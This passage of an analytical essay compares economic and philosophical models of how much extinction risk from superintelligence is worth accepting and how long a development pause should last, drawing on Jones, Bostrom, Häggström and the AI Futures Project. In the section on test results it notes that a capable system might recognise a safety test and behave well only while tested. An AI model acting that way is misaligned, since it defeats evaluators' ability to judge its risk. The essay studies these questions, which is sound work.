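where v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones starts from a VSL of $10 million and spreads it over 40 remaining years, which gives $250,000 a year, or about six times average consumption of $40,000. At 10 per cent growth, then, the AI is worth switching on only if δ is below 10 ÷ 6, or about 1.7 per cent a year. If δ is 2 per cent, society never starts. If δ is 1 per cent, society starts, and it stops once people have become so rich that a year of life is worth ten years of consumption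 instead of six.

How long that takes depends on the curvature of utility, which is how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. In Jones's spending model, this curvature is θ. When θ is 1, utility is logarithmic and every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, so going from $40,000 to $80,000 is as good as going from $80,000 to $160,000. When θ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and when θ is 3, a quarter as much. The table shows Jones's results for a yearly risk of 1 per cent.

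| Curvature | Years of use | Consumption rises by a factor of | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 1 (logarithmic) | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| θ = 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| θ = 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

With logarithmic utility, society should accept a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. But doubling the yearly risk from 1 to 2 per cent cuts the recommended period of AI use from forty years to zero. Jones describes both yearly risks as "completely made up", so the table helps show what the result depends on but is no use for deciding how long to run a real system.

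Richer people would also accept less risk. If θ is 2, an American who consumes half the national average values a year of life at only 2.5 times her annual consumption, and would accept a yearly risk of up to 4 per cent for the same growth. Someone who consumes twice the average values a year of life at 13 times her consumption and would accept no more than 0.8 per cent. The curve can't be applied to much poorer people, though, because below about $5,700 a year it implies that life is worse than death, which is absurd for the billions of people who live on less.

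Most macroeconomists who use this kind of utility function set θ at 1 or more, but the evidence on the right value is mixed. The studies Lashkari cites on how the VSL rises with income fit logarithmic utility (θ = 1) much better than a θ of 2, so they support the model's results that justify taking more risk. Economists have other reasons for choosing higher values, such as how people save and insure themselves.

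### Why limitless wealth justifies only a small risk

Some economists think AI could cause a singularity, in which growth accelerates until consumption becomes infinite. Jones finds that with logarithmic utility, society should accept any risk short of certain extinction to reach a singularity, because wellbeing rises without limit as consumption grows. He considers this result unappealing, which is one of his reasons for preferring a θ above 1.

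When θ is above 1, utility is bounded, meaning that there is a level of wellbeing that no amount of consumption can exceed. With θ at 2, Jones's figures imply that a year of life is worth

7 − 1/c

where c is consumption as a multiple of today's American average. An average life today scores 6, a life with ten times the consumption scores 6.9, and infinite consumption scores 7.

Jones uses a second model to turn this into a limit on risk. Society now makes a single decision to adopt the AI or not, and adoption carries a one-time chance of killing everyone. Without the AI, consumption still grows by 2 per cent a year and 1 per cent of people die each year. Ordinary growth would therefore bring much of the improvement anyway. Averaged over the future, with later years discounted, a year without AI scores 6.5. A singularity raises this to 7, so the highest risk worth taking is

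1 − 6.5/7 ≈ 7 per cent

An AI that delivered only 10 per cent growth would justify a risk of 4.9 per cent. Going from that growth to infinite wealth raises the justified risk by about two percentage points, because people who are already rich gain little from more money.

### Why longer life changes the answer

Extra years of life from better medicine don't run into the same limit. Jones supposes that AI also cuts the death rate from 1 to 0.5 per cent a year, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table gives the highest one-time risk of extinction that society should accept in each case.

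| Curvature | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and halved death rate | Infinite consumption and halved death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 1.01 (nearly logarithmic) | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| θ = 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| θ = 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

When θ is 2, halving the death rate raises the acceptable risk about sixfold. Nearly all of the increase comes from longer life. If growth stayed at 2 per cent and AI only halved the death rate, the acceptable risk would still be about 26 per cent. In *What Point Do We Decide AI's Risks Outweigh Its Promise*, from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, Jones calls this jump the surprise of his results. It happens because longer life and extinction risk can both be measured in years of life. Someone who gives up a chance of living to 100 for a chance of living to 200 is trading years for years, and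 being rich doesn't make the extra years less valuable.

Lowering the discount rate can either reduce or increase the acceptable risk. Jones's baseline discounts future wellbeing by 1 per cent a year, after allowing for births. When he lowers this rate to slightly below zero, the acceptable risk for a singularity without medical progress falls from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent, because extinction now destroys a more valuable future. If the death rate halves, the acceptable risk instead rises from 30 to 91 per cent. Part of that rise comes from counting people not yet born, since births continue at the same rate and longer lives make the population larger. Jones also gives an example in which the number of births per year is fixed and nobody discounts the future. Doubling lifespans then doubles the population, and a planner who adds up everyone's wellbeing would accept a 50 per cent risk of extinction.

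All of these limits assume that the AI is certain to deliver its medical benefits if it doesn't kill everyone. They are a good guide to how much doubling life expectancy would be worth, but they provide no evidence that AI would double it.

### Surgery for a fatal condition

The philosopher Nick Bostrom centres his argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) on longer life. The paper caused a stir partly because his 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to draw attention to the danger of extinction from AI. He adopts a person-affecting view, which counts only effects on people who exist, or will exist whatever we choose.

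His simplest model is a go/no-go choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left, which is global life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). With it, Bostrom assumes that medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, around 0.07 per cent a year. Someone who faced that risk every year would live for about 1/0.0007, or 1,400, more years. If a launch has a probability x of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy when

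(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds whenever x is below about 97 per cent. If success gave people 60 years instead of 1,400, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 per cent. An improvement in the quality of life raises it further. If those 60 years were each twice as good as a year now, the limit would be 67 per cent.

Bostrom compares humanity deciding whether to build superintelligence to a patient with advanced heart disease deciding whether to have surgery. The operation is far more dangerous than any single day of waiting, but the daily risk adds up, and without surgery the patient will probably die within months. Surgery also offers the chance of many more years in better health, so a doctor should weigh the risk of operating against both the risk of waiting and the years the patient could gain. Bostrom rejects other writers' comparison to Russian roulette because a person can stay safe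 by refusing to play. If humanity refuses to build superintelligence, people will keep dying, as about 170,000 do every day, and everyone now alive will eventually be among them.

The analogy would hold even if nobody lived for 1,400 years. For a person with 40 years left, a 10 per cent risk of immediate death takes away four years on average, and success would make up for that by adding only about four and a half years. Global life expectancy has risen by more than that since 2000. A small chance of a very long life would also be enough. If a safe superintelligence had only a one-in-ten chance of giving people 1,400 years, and otherwise added nothing, launching it would still raise life expectancy at any risk of death up to 77 per cent. People who say that no responsible society would take a one-in-ten chance of extinction therefore need a better argument than that the risk is too high.

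### Would people take the gamble?

The 97 per cent figure is much less robust than the argument behind it. Most of the 1,400 years are centuries away, and the formula gives a year in the distant future the same weight as next year. It also treats 1,400 years as exactly 35 times as good as 40. Bostrom relaxes both assumptions in his later models, which deal with when to launch. The table applies the same adjustments to the go/no-go choice, using his middle values.

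| Assumptions | Highest risk at which launching is better than never launching |
|---|---|
| 1,400 years, no adjustment | 97% |
| 1,400 years, with risk aversion over length of life | 93% |
| 1,400 years, discounted at 3% a year | 44% |
| 1,400 years, with discounting and risk aversion | 35% |
| 60 years, no adjustment | 33% |
| 60 years, with discounting and risk aversion | 11% |

Discounting largely determines these results. At 3 per cent a year, even an endless life is worth only about 33 undiscounted years. It is debatable whether people should discount their own future this way, since the model already accounts for the chance that they die first and the 3 per cent reflects pure impatience. Discounting also explains part of the gap between the two models. If survivors in Jones's model lived for 1,400 years instead of 200, the highest risk it would justify (with θ at 2 and infinite consumption)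 would rise only from 30 to 50 per cent.

Risk aversion makes surprisingly little difference, which is somewhat suspicious. Bostrom observes that few people would toss a coin between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. He models this reluctance by making the value of life rise with its length to the power of 0.74, a typical estimate from health economics. Under that assumption, a person with 40 years left would refuse a coin toss between death and 80 more years, but accept one between death and anything over 102. Many people would surely refuse that too. The estimates come from studies of how people value lives of ordinary length, and applying them to 1,400 years is at least as large an extrapolation as applying the VSL to a large risk of death. If the value of extra years levels off, as the value of extra consumption does in Jones's model, the highest acceptable risk could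 be far lower than 93 per cent even without discounting.

The extreme version is what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, that a person who reaches about seventy has had a full life and gains little from living longer. Someone aged 30 would then gain nothing from living to 1,400 except a better quality of life before seventy. If quality doubled, a risk of up to 50 per cent would be worth taking, but if it stayed the same, no risk would be. Bostrom thinks the view appeals to people because old age now often brings illness and loneliness, which the new medicine would remove. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in return for excellent health. The study is good evidence against treating the lives of the old as having little value, but weak evidence about the value of living for many centuries.

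The model also assumes that the worst outcome is death. In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the online forum LessWrong, one commenter argues that a near miss could be worse, because the powerful might keep control of the AI and hold everyone else in permanent servitude. If failure meant a 1,400-year life as bad as the successful one is good, the limit would fall from 97 to 49 per cent. Bostrom suggests, on the other hand, that a superintelligence with the wrong aims might not kill everyone, in which case society could tolerate a higher probability of getting those aims wrong.

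### Killing 97 per cent so that 3 per cent can live

The go/no-go formula uses only average life expectancy. Bostrom says in a footnote that the probability in his models can more generally represent the expected fraction of humanity that dies. Suppose launching superintelligence would certainly kill 97 per cent of people and give the other 3 per cent 1,400 years each. Out of every 100 people, 97 would lose 40 years each, a total of 3,880, and three would gain 1,360 years each, a total of 4,080. Average life expectancy would rise, so the launch would be an improvement by the formula, though nearly everyone would call it an atrocity. It would also pass a compensation test measured in years, although the losers would be dead and could not be compensated.

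A 97 per cent chance of killing everyone looks even worse than killing 97 per cent of people. If 3 per cent survive, about 240 million people, they can have children and humanity continues, whereas the gamble most likely leaves nobody. So anyone who condemns the killing and cares even slightly about humanity's survival seemingly must reject the gamble too. The problem remains with smaller numbers. Few people would agree to kill 10 per cent of humanity so that the rest could live for 1,400 years, yet the formula strongly favours doing so.

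Bostrom replies that the model shows only when a launch would raise life expectancy, not when it would be acceptable, and that even his fuller models do not on their own support any policy. He adds that killing a random part of the population may be wrong in a way that allowing technology to progress is not. A lottery would also leave people with very unequal lives, which matters to egalitarians even if everyone started with the same chance.

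Inequality is a real difference between the two cases, because in the gamble everyone shares the same fate. The distinction between killing and allowing progress is less convincing when the person deciding is a developer who knows the odds and presses the button. On balance, the objection succeeds against anyone who takes 97 per cent as permission to launch. It is much weaker against the surgery analogy, in which the patient accepts the risk for herself. Jones's models have the same weakness, since he too treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10 per cent of people. He acknowledges that many people see the two differently and that their view could lead to lower limits on acceptable risk.

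### Who consents to the operation?

The mathematician Olle Häggström argues that Bostrom's analysis denies humanity the choice a heart patient has to refuse surgery. In *Full speed ahead!*, he calls Bostrom's paper accelerationist and finds its omission of consent shockingly elitist. He thinks developers should have the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population before they build superintelligence, but he doesn't ask for unanimity, which would amount to a ban.

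He also objects that Bostrom measures people's wellbeing and ignores most of what they want. He suspects that most people, if asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, would not answer 95 per cent, 20 per cent or even 1 per cent, but would think the question was mad. This is a guess about public opinion, but Bostrom's approach does differ from ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which starts from what people would give up rather than how many years they would gain.

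Jan Kulveit similarly objects in the LessWrong discussion that the analysis leaves out some of what people alive today want. They want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end, and some want to live in a world they understand. Leaving these wishes out is like scheduling surgery without asking the patient. Other commenters stress that existing people care about humanity's future, so an analyst can include that preference without giving any weight to people who don't yet exist. How much weight those people deserve in their own right is a separate dispute.

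Bostrom considers concern for other people and thinks it roughly cancels out. Grandparents may want a later launch for the sake of their grandchildren, but young people may want an earlier one for the sake of their parents. This argument works for love between people who are already alive, but not for the wish that humanity should continue, because there is no opposite wish of similar strength to cancel it.

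Bostrom's broader defence is that he never claimed the person-affecting view was the whole truth. In the LessWrong discussion he describes it as one voice in a "moral parliament", and says that when ethics is complicated it helps to work out the implications of each view separately. He also argues that governments already act more as if they served existing citizens than as if they served all possible future people. Häggström anticipates this defence and is not persuaded. He accuses Bostrom of a motte-and-bailey tactic, in which a writer makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one under attack, and thinks Bostrom is responsible for publishing this half of the analysis first.

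The accusation has some merit. The paper says that it implies no particular policy, but it also calls surgery the "appropriate analogy" for superintelligence and offers the slogan "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should hurry towards the capability and then perhaps pause before using it. Most people will remember the slogan better than the disclaimer. Still, a bad influence on policymakers would not make the arithmetic wrong, and a preface to the online version advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers.

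Even if everyone cared only about their own lifespan, they would disagree about how much risk to accept from launching advanced AI. Suppose success adds 20 years to every life and failure kills everyone. A person with 60 years left gains on average only if the risk of failure is below 25 per cent, while a person with ten years left gains at any risk below 67 per cent. Bostrom accepts that the old, the sick and the poor have more reason to want an early launch than the young and comfortable. He thinks a policy that gives extra weight to the worst-off should move faster. A critic can reply that the same facts make consent more important, because a launch at a 50 per cent risk would sacrifice the interests of most young people to those of the old.

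### Does longer life require superintelligence?

The go/no-go model gives people 40 more years if nobody ever builds superintelligence, which rules out any great advance in medicine by other means. If people now alive have some chance q of reaching 1,400-year lifespans without superintelligence, the limit becomes

97% × (1 − q)

A one-in-four chance lowers it to 73 per cent and an even chance to 49 per cent. Commenters on LessWrong make versions of this objection, suggesting research on ageing, drugs found by weaker AI, and cryonics, which preserves people at death in the hope that later technology can revive them.

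Bostrom agrees that progress in longevity medicine or cryonics would be a reason to wait longer for superintelligence. But he says that research on ageing has been slow, and that hardly anyone signs up for cryonics even though existing methods may already preserve people well enough. Civilisation could also collapse from some other cause in the meantime. He calculates how the best launch date would change if death rates fell sharply beforehand, but doesn't estimate how likely that is. That probability matters more to the argument than the difference between 60 and 1,400 years might suggest, because a ban on superintelligence alone would let weaker systems keep helping medical researchers. If those systems could deliver the cures that Amodei predicts for the next five to ten years, much of the benefit in Bostrom's model would be available without superintelligence.

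## How long a pause would be worth its cost?

Governments could delay launching superintelligence until researchers have made it safer, rather than launching it today or never. But people would keep dying in the meantime. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or 0.76 per cent of a world population of 8.2 billion.

### The break-even

Suppose AI would end all deaths as soon as it arrived. About 0.76 per cent of humanity would die during a year's delay, and a catastrophe would kill everyone, so the delay would save lives in expectation if it lowered the probability of catastrophe by more than about 0.76 percentage points. The table gives the same calculation for other delays.

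| Delay | Deaths in the meantime | Cut in probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| 11 days (OpenAI's September pause) | 1.9 million | 0.02 points |
| 6 weeks (Anthropic's postponed training) | 7 million | 0.09 points |
| 1 year | 62 million | 0.76 points |
| 2 years (the top of Amodei's range) | 124 million | 1.5 points |
| 10 years | 620 million | 7.6 points |

A pause costs this much only if it delays AI worldwide by its full length. If one company stops for six weeks while its competitors carry on, the cures and the danger may both arrive as soon as they would have without the pause.

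AI is very unlikely to end all deaths, so the real break-even should be lower. Suppose it gave everyone ten extra years on top of an average of 40. Each person who died during the delay would lose ten years, while a catastrophe would take 50 from everyone, so the break-even would fall to about 0.15 percentage points. A slow rollout makes little difference. If the cures took ten years to reach everyone, a year's delay would cause 6.2 million extra deaths in each of those ten years, which is the same 62 million in total.

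Income lost to a pause raises the break-even risk reduction. An analyst can estimate the loss by projecting world output with AI on time and with AI a year late, then discounting the difference. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI would raise world growth from 3 to 10 per cent a year for a decade. Starting a year late would leave output about 6 per cent lower in each of those ten years, after which the delayed economy would have caught up. If world output starts at today's $110 trillion and the discount rate is 3 per cent, the loss is roughly $100 trillion. If the VSL rises in proportion to income, reducing worldwide risk by one percentage point is worth about $130 trillion, so the lost income adds nearly 0.8 points to the break-even and doubles it. With logarithmic utility it adds only about half a point, because most of the loss comes when people are already much richer.

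### When to stop waiting

The break-even tells a government whether one particular delay is worthwhile. To find the best length, let P(t) be the probability that a launch at time t kills everyone, and let m be the yearly death rate. The share of people now alive who survive both the wait and the launch is

e^(−mt) × (1 − P(t))

This share rises for as long as the risk falls fast enough to make up for the deaths. It peaks when

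yearly fall in P = m × (1 − P)

The right side includes 1 − P, the chance of success, because a person who dies during the wait has lost a longer life only if the launch would have worked. If safety research cuts the risk by a constant proportion, at a continuous rate r, the yearly fall is r × P and the rule becomes a target:

launch when P = m / (m + r)

The target doesn't depend on the starting risk. A higher starting risk only means a longer wait to reach it.

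Suppose the risk starts at 20 per cent and halves every two years, so that r is 0.35. With Bostrom's death rate of 2.5 per cent a year, the best time to launch under the rule is after about 3.1 years, when the risk has fallen to 6.7 per cent. With the actual death rate of 0.76 per cent, it is after about 6.5 years, when the risk has fallen to 2.1 per cent. The starting risk and its rate of decline are invented for illustration, and the results are not published estimates.

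Bostrom chose 2.5 per cent because it gives the average person 40 more years if everyone faces the same risk of death every year. In reality the risk rises with age, so a population can have 40 years left on average while fewer than 1 per cent die each year. A rate of 2.5 per cent would mean 205 million deaths a year, more than three times the true number. The actual rate is clearly better for a wait of a few years, though it would rise slowly as the people now alive grew older, which makes 6.5 years a slight overestimate. Bostrom's constant death rate therefore biases his models against short pauses.

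How fast safety research lowers the risk matters just as much. The next table again starts from 20 per cent.

| Time for the risk to halve | Best wait, 2.5% death rate | Best wait, 0.76% death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.7 years | 2.6 years |
| 2 years | 3.1 years | 6.5 years |
| 5 years | 1.9 years | 9.8 years |
| 10 years | none | 10.2 years |
| 20 years | none | 3.2 years |

A long pause is not worthwhile when safety research is quick, because the remaining risk soon becomes too small to justify waiting longer, or when it is very slow, because a year of waiting reduces the risk too little. Bostrom finds the same pattern, with the longest delays at intermediate to slow rates of progress. If the risk halves every ten years, it is best to launch immediately at a 20 per cent risk under one of the two death rates, and to wait a decade under the other.

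### Discounting and a better life

Bostrom adds discounting, a better quality of life after a successful launch, and risk aversion over length of life. Applying his formulas to the same example gives the results below, with the risk at launch in brackets. The first row differs slightly from the simple rule because he assumes that survivors still have a small yearly risk of death.

| Assumptions | Best wait, 2.5% death rate | Best wait, 0.76% death rate |
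|---|---|---|
| Longer life only | 3.2 years (6.5%) | 6.7 years (1.9%) |
| Longer life, discounted at 3% a year | 3.5 years (6.0%) | 7.0 years (1.8%) |
| Life also twice as good, no discounting | 3.2 years (6.6%) | 6.6 years (2.0%) |
| Life also twice as good, discounted at 3% | 2.0 years (9.9%) | 3.6 years (5.8%) |
| The same, with risk aversion | 2.8 years (7.7%) | 4.3 years (4.6%) |
| Life limitlessly better, discounted at 3% | 1.1 years (13.7%) | 2.1 years (9.8%) |

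Discounting can make the best launch date later or earlier. If AI only lengthens life, people should wait longer, because discounting greatly reduces the value of the distant centuries a successful launch would add but barely reduces the weight of dying soon. If AI also makes life much better, discounting favors launching sooner, because waiting means spending the near years, which count most, at a lower quality of life. At the actual death rate, a doubling of quality combined with discounting nearly halves the wait.

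Even a limitlessly good future doesn't justify an immediate launch at a 20 per cent risk. If the future is good enough, the years before launch hardly count, and people should maximise their chance of living to enjoy what comes after. Some waiting still improves that chance.

### Pausing when the system is ready

The calculation so far unrealistically assumes that the risk falls at a steady rate and that developers could launch at any time. Bostrom divides the wait into two phases, the years before anyone has a system that could be launched and any deliberate pause after that. During the first phase, researchers can study only weaker systems and don't know what the final design will be. Once the real system exists, they can run it under controlled conditions, look for failures and use it to speed up their own work. Bostrom expects a burst of progress that soon fades. In his scenarios the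 risk falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for the first weeks or months, 25 per cent for about another year, 5 or 10 per cent for several years, and 2 per cent from then on.

Suppose a finished system has a 20 per cent risk. Three months at the fastest rate of progress cut this to 15 per cent, and a year at the next rate cuts it to 11 per cent. After that, the risk falls by only a tenth each year. At that pace, and with Bostrom's death rate, the simple rule is to launch at any risk below 19 per cent, so the pause ends after 15 months. This is typical of his results, in which the best pause often lasts months or a few years. With the actual death rate, the pause would last almost five more years under the simple rule, until the risk was below 7 per cent. But if the analyst also doubles the quality of life and discounts at 3 per cent, the pause is again 15 months. The case for a short pause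 depends heavily on how much people want a better life sooner, and only partly on saving those who would die.

Bostrom also considers a decision-maker who can shorten the first phase. In many of his scenarios this is the best choice, because the final months of work on the real system are so productive that reaching them early is worth losing some preparation. In one scenario that would take five years by default and needs no long pause, it is best to launch after only 1.3 years. He therefore advises hurrying towards the capability and slowing down before using it.

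The advice to pause at the end is much easier to accept than the advice to hurry before it. A developer who hurries needs to be able to stop, and the competition that makes everyone hurry also makes it hard to stop. Bostrom's model also assumes that the burst of safety progress will be as large for a team that rushed as for one that spent years preparing.

The death rate may also change during the pause. Systems just short of superintelligence could help people make new bioweapons or provoke a war, which would raise the death rate and shorten the best pause. Doubling the death rate has a fairly modest effect in Bostrom's model. A medical breakthrough would lengthen the best pause as soon as people could see it coming. In his example, people become confident that the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90 per cent within five years. They could then postpone superintelligence for 50 years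 with fewer deaths than in a ten-year wait today. In his numerical results, even a fall in mortality to the level he expects from superintelligence lengthens the best pause only moderately at a 3 per cent discount rate, though much more at 1.5 per cent.

### Waiting for test results

In practice a government wouldn't know whether the risk was 1 per cent or 80 per cent. Bostrom models this uncertainty with a finished system whose initial risk could be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 per cent, each equally likely. Researchers run a safety test whenever their work has cut the risk by another fifth. A system with a 20 per cent risk fails one test in five, and one with an 80 per cent risk fails four in five.

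Such a test is crude but informative. Leaving aside safety progress between tests, the average risk starts at 50 per cent, falls to about 20 per cent after one pass and 12 per cent after a second, and rises to 80 per cent if the system fails the first test. The best plan is to let the test results determine when to launch, because any date fixed in advance would be too late for a safe system or too early for a dangerous one. Bostrom finds that this usually leads to launch within a year or two, with longer delays when the system starts out very risky. In his model, testing improves the expected outcome, sometimes by shortening the wait and sometimes by lowering the risk at launch.

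He stresses that tests help only if decision-makers are willing to act on them. The model also assumes that a system's chance of failing a test equals its true risk. A capable system that recognised a test and behaved well for its duration would pass too often, so a string of passes would be much weaker evidence than these figures suggest.

### The value of one more month

In Bostrom's models, the risk begins at launch. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* instead spreads it over a period of rapid development, which begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 per cent chance that humans irreversibly lose control. Both figures are subjective estimates by the AI Futures Project.

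One laboratory divides its computing power among making AI more capable (50 per cent), safety research (5 per cent) and customers (45 per cent). Some danger comes from every month that a model of a given capability is in use, and some comes from each step to a stronger model. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces both kinds of danger for all later models, by 8.3 per cent for each month of research at the usual effort. A short pause stops the steps but leaves the current model in use, so the value of a month's pause is

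v = k × A − w

where A is the danger that still lies ahead, k is the rate at which safety research reduces it, and w is the danger of keeping the current model in use for another month.

The model measures danger as a cumulative hazard H, which corresponds to a probability of 1 − e^(−H). A probability of 75 per cent is a hazard of 1.386. At the start of the period, then,

v = 0.0861 × 1.386 − 0.0024 = 0.117

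or about three percentage points off the probability of catastrophe for the first month. The value falls as development continues and turns negative at month 15.9. By then the current model is dangerous to keep in use, and little development remains for new knowledge to make safer. The exact date depends on what the laboratory does with its computing power during the pause.

| Use of the computing power freed by the pause | Speed of safety learning | Value of the first month | Month when a pause stops helping |
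|---|---|---|---|
| Safety effort stays as usual | 1 | 0.117 | 15.9 |
| Capability researchers' share goes to safety | 2.16 | 0.255 | 16.7 |
| Everything goes to customers | 0.5 | 0.057 | 14.8 |

The paper leaves out the people who die of ordinary causes during a pause. These deaths amount to 0.06 per cent of humanity each month, so counting them would subtract about 0.0006 from v. That is less than a hundredth of the first month's value and would barely change the date when a pause stops helping.

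A pause also looks worthwhile at much lower levels of risk. In this model, a 12-month pause at the start, with safety effort as usual and computing power held constant, cuts the cumulative hazard by 63 per cent, which lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 40 per cent. If all the dangers were proportionally smaller, the same pause would save more lives than it lost whenever the full-speed risk was above about 1.2 per cent. But the 63 per cent is largely an assumption, because the productivity of safety research was chosen so that a year's pause would bring the risk down to 40 per cent, the level the AI Futures Project expects if outside assessors can cap each company's risk. If a year's pause is assumed to help only a little, the same equations give a much smaller benefit.

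The model is more informative about when to pause. An early pause does better in it, whereas Bostrom favours a late one, mainly because the model and Bostrom make different assumptions about when the danger occurs. If nothing can go wrong before launch, researchers may as well wait for the system they most need to study, but if every month of development is dangerous, knowledge gained early makes more of those months safer. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* also tests Bostrom's idea that stronger models make safety research more productive. With a 12-month pause that moves capability researchers' computing power to safety, the best start is usually at or near the beginning. It moves to month 9.2 if safety research becomes three times as productive by the end and half of the early knowledge becomes useless along the way. Even then, pausing at the beginning loses only a little of the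 benefit, leaving a risk of 30 per cent, compared with 27 per cent at the best date. Pausing in the last two months can make things worse.

### How much time is available?

A long pause is useless if a rival overtakes the country that adopts it. The AI Futures Project estimates that the closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leading country's progress stopped. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* therefore examines whether a regulator can promise both that the monthly risk will never exceed a fixed ceiling and that no stage of development will arrive more than a year late.

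How long a pause is worth its cost depends on how productive safety research is. At the productivity the model assumes, a rule that slows development just enough to stay under the ceiling delays it by exactly one year. At half that productivity the delay is 25 months, and at a quarter it is 52. Below 57 per cent of the assumed productivity, no policy in the model can meet both commitments. A regulator has to write the rule before knowing how productive the research will be. The 6.5 years in the earlier example are therefore not achievable for a country acting alone.

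Because computing power would quadruple during a one-year delay, a laboratory could spend that year on safety research alone and then follow its original development path with one eighth of its computing power instead of half. If the other seven eighths went to safety, the risk would be 8 per cent at the lowest productivity for which the plan meets both promises. Customers would lose all service for the first 30 months and 13 per cent of the value of five years' service. If the regulator could be confident of the assumed productivity, a milder version with 7.5 months of learning would meet both promises, and customers would lose 4.1 per cent of that value.

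Some of this safety could be gained without delaying any advance in capability. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, uses the same technology to model taking the extra computing power for safety from customers while capability research continues as usual. Customers give up the equivalent of about two months of service during the 18-month period, mostly early on. The risk falls from 75 to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent if it starts lower. A fair analysis should therefore compare a pause with this alternative as well as with full speed, and credit the pause only with the further reduction in risk while counting the full cost of the delay.

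### Learning before an irreversible step

A government that waits can still launch next year, but it can't undo the launch of a fatal system. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value". Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman apply this kind of reasoning to new technology in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). In their model, as Gan summarises it, adoption is gradual when society learns about the technology's risks over time. A society that adopts slowly has less to lose if it discovers that the technology is dangerous.

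The option value depends on what people could do if they learned that an AI was unsafe. For example, an AI might have a 10 per cent chance of a fatal flaw, which a year of study would reveal for certain. If the AI is safe, it gives everyone 1,400 years. If it is flawed and nobody can repair it, people ban it and live their ordinary 40 years. Without a repair, the study saves an average of four years per person (10 per cent of 40), but deaths during the year of study take away about nine, so an immediate launch is better. If researchers could repair the flaw within another decade, the same study would save well over a hundred years per person. The study would also clearly be worth the delay if a safe AI gave people 60 years instead of 1,400, even if nobody could ever repair the flaw.

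Irreversibility alone is therefore a weaker argument for waiting than it first appears, at least for someone who counts only the lifespans of people now alive and expects an enormous gain from success. Waiting also causes irreversible losses, because people die in the meantime. It becomes much more attractive when the time would be enough to fix safety problems as well as find them.

Some lessons also come only from using a technology. Gan contrasts Acemoglu and Lensman with Joshua Gans, who finds that learning from adoption generally favours faster adoption. For AI, learning during a pause and learning from use both matter. Researchers can study a model's internal workings during a pause, but OpenAI learned about some of its security failures by running its agents. An experiment with limited access might give researchers much of that information with far less danger, provided they could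 contain the system.

### How a pause could backfire

The calculations so far all assume that developers stop and that governments let them start again at the right time. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could do harm if it were done badly. Work could move to secret programmes or less cautious countries. An exemption for national security could shift work from civilian companies to the military, where there would be less public oversight and perhaps less competent safety research. Regulators could demand paperwork that slows useful products without making dangerous ones safer. Even a failed campaign for a pause could do damage if no catastrophe followed and the public stopped listening to warnings.

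Supporters of a pause reply that many of these describe a pause that didn't happen. If developers evade a ban, the fault lies in its enforcement, and the remedy is a better ban. That is a fair defence of the goal, but a government choosing a policy has to consider the pause it is likely to get. Suppose a one-year pause would cut the probability of catastrophe by five percentage points if it held and raise it by two if developers evaded it. The pause would then need about a 40 per cent chance of holding to beat the 0.76-point break-even. Supporters could accept this and still favour the pause, since an even chance of success would be enough.

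Bostrom fears that enforcing a pause through a strong control system could push the world towards totalitarianism. Supporters of a pause point out that controls on nuclear material have not required a world government, and say that large data centres are no harder to monitor. Sceptics answer that better algorithms will let people do more with small machines, so inspectors would have to monitor ever more of them. The comparison with nuclear material is therefore more convincing for a pause of a year or two than for one of several decades.

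### Stockpiled computing power

If chip production continues during a pause, developers restart with far more computing power than they had when they stopped. Bostrom and the AI Futures Project both warn that this could cause a sudden jump in capability. People would also have had less experience with intermediate systems.

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, however, extra computing power can make a pause safer, because a laboratory that catches up quickly spends fewer months with each of the most dangerous models. A 12-month pause at the start lowers the risk by 4.7 points even if researchers learn nothing during it. If the pause begins after month 12.8, it raises the risk, because the danger from the model already in use outweighs this gain. A rule that permanently limits the share of computing power for capability research raises the risk by 5.4 points when safety research achieves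 nothing, because it prolongs the dangerous period.

The favourable result depends on the assumption that a step from one model to the next is equally dangerous however quickly the laboratory takes it. Anyone worried about a sudden jump would reject that assumption. People need time to notice and correct problems, so a given gain in capability is probably more dangerous over a week than over a year. Extending the pause to chip production and research on algorithms can avoid such a jump, but a wider pause is harder to enforce and delays more of the benefits.

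### The danger of never restarting

A temporary pause could also become permanent. Bostrom compares the people in charge to a swimmer who has decided to enter cold water but keeps putting it off. Each time the launch date arrives, another short delay looks sensible. Even without weakness of will, the delays could continue if the people in charge at each launch date are healthy enough to prefer waiting and are replaced before the next one by a new group with the same preference.

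On Bostrom's assumptions, a 1 per cent chance that a pause becomes permanent is about as bad as another year or more of delay. Supporters respond that a pause should have no fixed end, because governments should lift it when there is broad agreement that the technology is safe or that the remaining risk is worth taking. An expiry date would protect against an accidental permanent ban, but it would also let developers restart while the risk was still high. A compromise is to make the pause expire unless governments renew it based on published safety tests.

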